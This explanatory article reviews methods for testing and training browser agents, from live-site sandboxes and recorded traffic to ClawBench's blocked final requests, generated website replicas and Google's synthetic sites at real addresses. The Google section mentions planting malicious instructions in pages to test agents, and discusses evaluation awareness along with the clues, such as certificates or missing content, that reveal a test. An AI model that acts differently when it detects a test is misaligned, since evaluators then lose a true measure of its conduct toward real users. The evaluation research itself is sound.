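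Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes the company's tests of browser agents in Chrome. It calls testing on the public web "ineffective", because the web keeps changing, and "irresponsible", because agents can cause harm. Google wants every run to start from the same state, with no side effects left over from earlier runs.

The two sides agree on most of the facts. Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat their tests exactly, and Chae and colleagues accept that their copies differ from the originals. Whether exact repeatability or fidelity to the originals matters more depends on what the experimenter wants to claim.

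### What a sandbox for each run contains

Yang and colleagues run each task in its own sandbox, an isolated container with its own browser. They write that this prevents "crashes, stale cookies, memory leaks, and site-specific side effects" from contaminating other runs. The first three occur inside the sandbox, so deleting it removes them. The claim about side effects is too strong, because deleting the sandbox does not undo changes on the site's servers, which are outside it.

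One of their example tasks is to find a particular pair of clogs and add it to the cart. If the agent has not logged in, the sandbox is usually enough, because the next run starts without the cookie that links the browser to the guest's cart. It would not be enough if the agent placed an order, posted a product review or added an address to a shared account, because the site would keep those changes.

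Runs can affect one another through a site's defences even when the agents don't use an account. Yang and colleagues ran 80 to 100 sandboxes at once during training. If several sandboxes share a network address, a site may respond to their combined traffic by showing all of them a CAPTCHA.

Blocking by a website can distort training. Yang and colleagues compare five runs of each task. Suppose all five would have succeeded, but the site blocks the last two. The rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each successful run an advantage of +0.82 and each blocked run −1.22. Without the blocks, all five advantages would be zero. The update discourages whatever the model wrote in the blocked runs, even if it was the same sensible plan as in the successful ones.

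Their software can exclude runs that fail because of the infrastructure, but a CAPTCHA page, like the lamp shop's "sold out" page, may load normally, so the run counts as an ordinary failure. The software also discards groups of runs with identical rewards, but groups in which only some runs were blocked stay in the update.

Some evidence suggests that the model learned about the defences as well as the tasks. Over 80 training updates, the share of steps in which it discussed CAPTCHAs, refused access or similar obstacles rose from 14.2% to 23.7%. This knowledge may help an agent on the real web, but the reward doesn't distinguish between learning to handle obstacles and learning to expect them.

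WebGym's training rule is less exposed to this problem because it increases the probability of actions in successful runs and ignores failed ones. A blocked run therefore wastes time but doesn't make the model less likely to follow a good plan.

### Tasks that only ask for information

An evaluator can avoid most lasting changes by choosing tasks that only require finding information, such as the price of a lamp in an online shop. But searching and viewing pages still leave traces. The shop may add the lamp to a list of recently viewed products, count the search in its list of popular searches, or treat many quick page views as a sign of a bot. One visit rarely matters, but thousands of training runs could move the lamp up the list of popular products and make it easier for later runs to find.

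Zhang and colleagues counted such background activity in 1,224 agent runs. Apart from the final submissions, the browsers sent 177,687 requests with methods that normally write data (POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE), or about 145 per run:

| Purpose | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Tracking and advertising by other companies | 57.1% |
| Anti-bot challenges, and queries that sites send as POST | 41.5% |
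| Logins | 0.7% |
| Carts and other session data | 0.2% |
| Form checks | 0.2% |
| Requests containing words such as "submit", "checkout" or "payment" | 0.26% |

They inspected the 464 requests in the last group and found none that caused an irreversible effect of the task. The tasks involve filling in forms, so a purely informational task would probably cause fewer logins and cart changes, but it would still trigger tracking.

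These figures also show that an evaluator cannot make a browser read-only by blocking every POST request, because many pages need these requests to load their content or pass an anti-bot check. It is safer to give the agent no login or payment details, so that most consequential actions fail.

The tasks also need checking. In an example task from WebGym, the agent must compare the items on a page and add the one with the lowest unit price to the shopping cart.

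Even when a task only reads information from a site, the correct answer can change when the site does. A lamp that cost $25 on Monday may cost $29 on Friday, so the evaluator needs a reference answer from the time of the run. To compare two agents, the evaluator can alternate between them on the same task within a few minutes, so that a price change or a new layout will usually affect both. This comparison is fairer than one between scores from different months, though the test still won't be repeatable next month.

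### Recorded traffic

Another approach is to visit the website once, record its traffic and replay the recording. An early example is World of Bits (2017), which also produced the toy pages of MiniWoB. *WebAnything* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes it as preserving captured content through replay.

Typically, a proxy stores each request and the site's response. During a later run, the proxy answers each matching request with the stored response, so the real site receives nothing. A reset is easy because the recording never changes, and the agent sees the same prices and stock in every run.

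The difficulty begins when an agent makes a request that nobody recorded. Suppose the recording contains a search for "desk lamp", and the agent searches for "reading lamp". The proxy can respond in several ways, each with a drawback:

- If it returns an error, the agent may fail because of a sensible search.
- If it returns the closest recorded response, the agent sees results for a different search.
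- If it forwards the request to the live site, the run mixes old and current data and can have side effects again.
- If it ends the run and excludes it from the score, the remaining runs are those that stayed close to the recorded path.

Longer runs are more likely to include a request that was not recorded. If each step has a 5% chance of making one, only about half of 13-step runs finish without any (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51). Reinforcement learning makes unrecorded requests more likely because the model has to try unfamiliar actions to improve.

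A proxy that replays recorded responses cannot always choose the right one from the request alone. The browser may send the same request for the cart page before and after the agent adds a lamp, but the first response should show an empty cart and the second should show the lamp. The proxy must therefore keep track of what the agent has done, so it must reproduce some of the shop's program. Replaying a recorded order confirmation is riskier still, because the proxy would show it even to an agent that had entered the wrong address.

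*Weblica* (Kar, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) combines recorded traffic with websites that a language model generates from real examples to create thousands of training environments. The generated sites can respond to actions that nobody recorded, but their responses come from new code rather than the original website.

### Blocking the final request

ClawBench lets agents use the real website until the last moment. It has 153 tasks on 144 platforms, and each task goes through the following steps:

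1. A person completes the task in a browser that records the screen, the actions and the network traffic.
2. An annotator identifies the request that would make the result permanent, and notes its address pattern, its method and the fields it must contain.
3. An agent attempts the task in a fresh browser profile while software watches its requests and lets the others through.
4. When a request matches the annotation, the software saves its contents and blocks it before it reaches the site.
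5. A language model compares the agent's run with the human one, looks at the saved request if there is one, and decides whether the agent passed.

If the agent in run A clicks the order button for the last lamp, the shop never receives the order, so the lamp is still in stock for run B without anyone resetting the shop.

In the human reference runs, the software blocked every final request and did not wrongly block any navigation. However, the annotators identified the final requests from these same runs, so the result shows only that the rules work on the paths they came from. An agent might use an express-payment button that sends the order to a different web address, and a rule written for the ordinary checkout would miss that request. Zhang and colleagues therefore describe a "task-scoped safety envelope" rather than a guarantee for arbitrary browsing.

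The benchmark excludes tasks that cannot be made safe by blocking a single request. These include payments and subscriptions with no safe stopping point, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and tasks with several irreversible steps. It also excludes sites that require a code sent by phone or an official identity document. The remaining tasks each have one final step that can be safely blocked, so they may not represent everyday tasks in general.

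The software still lets some lasting changes through. In a task on the scheduling site Doodle, a model had to create a poll. It first created an account, and the software then blocked the request for the poll. The account remained on Doodle's servers, so if a later run used the same email address, the site would probably show a message that the account already existed.

#### An attempted submission

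A blocked request shows that the agent tried to submit something, but not that the site would have accepted the order, because the site had no chance to reject it. The delivery address might be outside the shop's area, the bank might decline the card, or another customer might have bought the lamp first.

The request may also be incomplete. In a cosmetics purchase, the shop's checkout sent a preliminary request while the agent was still typing the street address. The software detected it as a match, although the address, city and telephone number were empty. In a food order, the request lacked the cart's identifier, although the agent had said the items in the cart were correct. The judge failed both runs, but a scorer that checked only for a matching request might have passed them.

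At least 104 of the recorded successes came from runs in which the software blocked no final request. The published success rates of the eight models correspond to 215 passes, but the software blocked a final request in only 111 runs. The rules allow an agent to pass if something stops it at an accepted end point after it has completed all the earlier steps. This may be a reasonable way to credit an agent, but such a pass is weaker evidence than a saved order with the right contents.

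#### How far to trust the scores

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, more than any other model in the paper. Qwen 3.5 and GLM-5 each completed about a quarter, and GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. In at least half of GPT-5.4's runs, the browser sent no web requests, which partly explains its low score.

The judge was also Claude Sonnet 4.6. Zhang and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of a human reviewer and found 93.5% agreement on Claude's own runs and 85.0% on GPT-5.4's. The second figure is less reassuring than it looks because all the agreement came from runs that both considered failures. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, so no run was passed by both.

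The models in the paper are no longer the newest, so their scores do not show the limit of current agents. In June 2026 the project's description, by NAIL Group, still said that the best agent completed "about 1 in 3" tasks. The project's leaderboard, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench*, has added 130 newer tasks on 63 platforms and changed the scoring. It first checks whether the software intercepted a matching request, then uses a language model to judge whether the request's contents fulfil the instruction. A run must pass both checks for full success. Many runs that passed in the paper had no intercepted request, so the paper's scores are not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

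### Building replicas automatically

A replica gives the experimenter back control of the server state, but someone has to build it. Language models have made this much cheaper. VeriEnv, a system by Chae and colleagues, gives screenshots of a real website to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. The agent writes the pages, the server program, a database and scripts for starting and resetting the site. It then tests the copy in a browser and fixes the faults it finds. Building a website and creating its tasks takes 83.5 minutes and costs $3.60 on average.

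The system produced 149 websites with 7,400 tasks. Each task comes with a short program that queries the replica to find the correct result. For example, one task on a replica of an apartment-rental site is to find the first listing in Columbus, Ohio, when results are sorted by price. The program runs the same search directly and stores the listing's name and price for the scorer.

Four graduate students checked a sample of 30 tasks and judged 90% to be executable, but the scorer was right in only 76%. The most common cause was an incomplete reset. The database was filled with randomly generated data, and the reset did not preserve the random seeds. A different apartment could be the cheapest after a reset, but the scorer's expected answer stayed the same, so an agent that correctly named the new apartment would fail. Chae and colleagues fix such errors by rerunning the query program to update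 the expected answer. A replica that is resettable in principle can still have this fault undetected until somebody tests the reset.

#### A separate program to check the copy

WebAnything, a system by Xie and colleagues, starts from a real web address. One part of the system explores the site, records what the page looks like before and after each action, and builds a local copy. A separate verifier, which cannot edit the code, operates a frozen version of the copy and compares it with the records. If the records show how a button should behave and the copy behaves differently, the first part repairs the copy. If the records don't show how the button should behave, the first part returns to the original site to collect more evidence.

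The system has produced 244 websites and 12,984 tasks that an agent has completed and a scorer has accepted. The builder's own checks passed in 219 of 229 pairs of reports, while the verifier found supported discrepancies in 39 pairs from 22 sites. This suggests that a builder should not be the only judge of its work, but the evidence is limited because only one of the 39 comparisons is certain to have involved the same version of the site. The verifier later confirmed that faults in a copy of the travel site Ctrip, including a reset fault, had been repaired.

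A copy of a website can look accurate even if some of its functions don't work. Xie and colleagues compared WebAnything's copies of five websites with those of WebHarbor, a project in which people and coding agents build copies together. In a blind comparison of 14 pages, reviewers preferred WebAnything's version of 12 and rated the other two as ties. But WebAnything's copies passed 63.3% of the interaction tests, while WebHarbor's passed 76.7%.

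Neither VeriEnv nor WebAnything can read the original site's server code or database. The explorer can learn that the cart shows one lamp after a click, but not what the shop does when two customers order the last lamp at the same moment. The builder has to guess such rules or leave them out. An order in the replica's database is good evidence that the agent completed the transaction there, but the original shop may have different rules.

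#### Whether the training transfers

After training on VeriEnv, a four-billion-parameter model solved 23 of 165 tasks on WebArena-Lite, up from 13. Another small model gained 9.1 percentage points. Training on WebAnything raised a nine-billion-parameter model's success rate by 9.9 points on REAL, 13.3 points on WebArena-Verified and about six points on Odysseys-Easy.

Researchers can reset the sites in WebArena and REAL. The gains on these benchmarks show that practice on one set of controlled sites can help on another, but not that it helps on a live website. Chae and colleagues also tested their agents on Online-Mind2Web, whose tasks use live sites, and report that the agents generalise to unseen websites.

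Better evidence would come from training the same model twice, once on live sites and once on replicas of them, with equal numbers of runs. Experimenters could then test the two versions alternately on other live sites. If the replica-trained version did as well, the case for training on live sites would be much weaker. If it did worse, they could look for the missing feature by adding slow pages, pop-ups or anti-bot checks to the replicas one at a time.

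### Synthetic sites at real addresses

Google's mirror dimension serves replicas of websites at the real sites' addresses. When an agent opens YouTube's ordinary address, the sandbox running its browser sends the connection to a local proxy. The proxy returns a synthetic site, and the request never reaches the public internet.

Chrome would normally reject this substitution because websites prove their identity with digital certificates, and the proxy does not have YouTube's. The proxy instead creates a certificate for each address as needed, and the test browser accepts it because Google has installed the matching certificate authority in that browser. An outside attacker would need administrator access to a user's computer to do the same there.

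Google builds the synthetic sites with three kinds of language-model agent. One writes a specification, another writes the code, and several critics use the site and report faults. The sites keep state, so a web agent can fill a cart and go through a checkout. Because Google controls the sites and the network, it can restore the same clean baseline before every run. It can also hide malicious instructions in a page to test whether an agent follows them.

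The real addresses are meant to reduce evaluation awareness, in which a model suspects it is in a test and behaves differently. Google found that telling an agent to visit an obvious sandbox address easily caused this. An agent that believes its purchases are not real might order a lamp without checking the price, or it might be more careful than usual because it expects someone to grade it. Either way, the score would poorly predict how it would behave with a real customer's card.

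An authentic address removes only one clue that a site is a test. Google acknowledges that a static or half-finished page can also reveal this. A model might notice that a familiar site lacks well-known content, and an agent that can inspect the certificate could see that an unfamiliar authority issued it. Comparisons between runs remain useful even if the agent recognises the test, because the clean baseline does not depend on the site seeming real.

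### Test modes and dedicated accounts

Some companies provide ways to practise without real consequences. Payment companies, for example, often have a test mode in which special card numbers produce accepted or declined payments and no money moves. The operator of a self-hosted lamp shop can connect it to this test mode, but an experimenter cannot switch somebody else's shop to test mode.

A payment vendor's test mode does not fully reproduce real payments. It may accept a card that a bank's fraud check would refuse, and it covers only the vendor's own service, not the shop's stock or confirmation emails. Resetting the shop does not erase the vendor's records of test payments.

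On a live site, using a separate account for each run keeps carts, saved addresses and order histories apart, but the runs still share the site's stock, its public reviews and any limits on a shared network address. A reused account may keep cancelled orders from earlier runs. After a hundred runs, it may look unlike any normal customer's account, and the site may treat it differently.

New accounts avoid this history but are hard to create in large numbers, because many sites require a telephone number for each account or forbid one person to have several. Yang and colleagues used 240 runs in each of 90 updates during their main training stage. A separate account for each run would have required 21,600 accounts, not counting the groups they discarded.

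Most of these obstacles are smaller if the site owner gives permission. The owner can create accounts, exempt them from anti-bot checks and directly delete the orders placed through them. But agents using exempt accounts don't face the defences that ordinary users' agents would.

### What each approach can support

| Approach | A claim it can support | A claim it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Live site, new browser sandbox for each run | The agent completed the task on the site as it was at that time. | Earlier runs had no effect on this one. |
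| Informational tasks on a live site | The agent found the price that the shop displayed that day. | The run left no trace, or someone can repeat it exactly later. |
| Recorded traffic | Agents that stayed within the recording saw the same stored responses. | An agent that took another path failed through its own fault. |
| Blocked final request | The agent tried to submit an order with these contents. | The shop would have committed the order. |
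| Replica with a tested reset | The agent committed the order in the replica, and runs started from equivalent states. | The original shop would have responded in the same way. |
| Synthetic site at a real address | Agents behaved this way from the same baseline, without an obvious sandbox address. | The agents did not suspect a test. |
| Vendor's test mode | The vendor's test service accepted the payment. | A real bank would have accepted the card. |
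| Dedicated account on a live site | The run did not inherit another run's cart or order history, if the account was new. | Runs did not compete for stock or share a request limit. |
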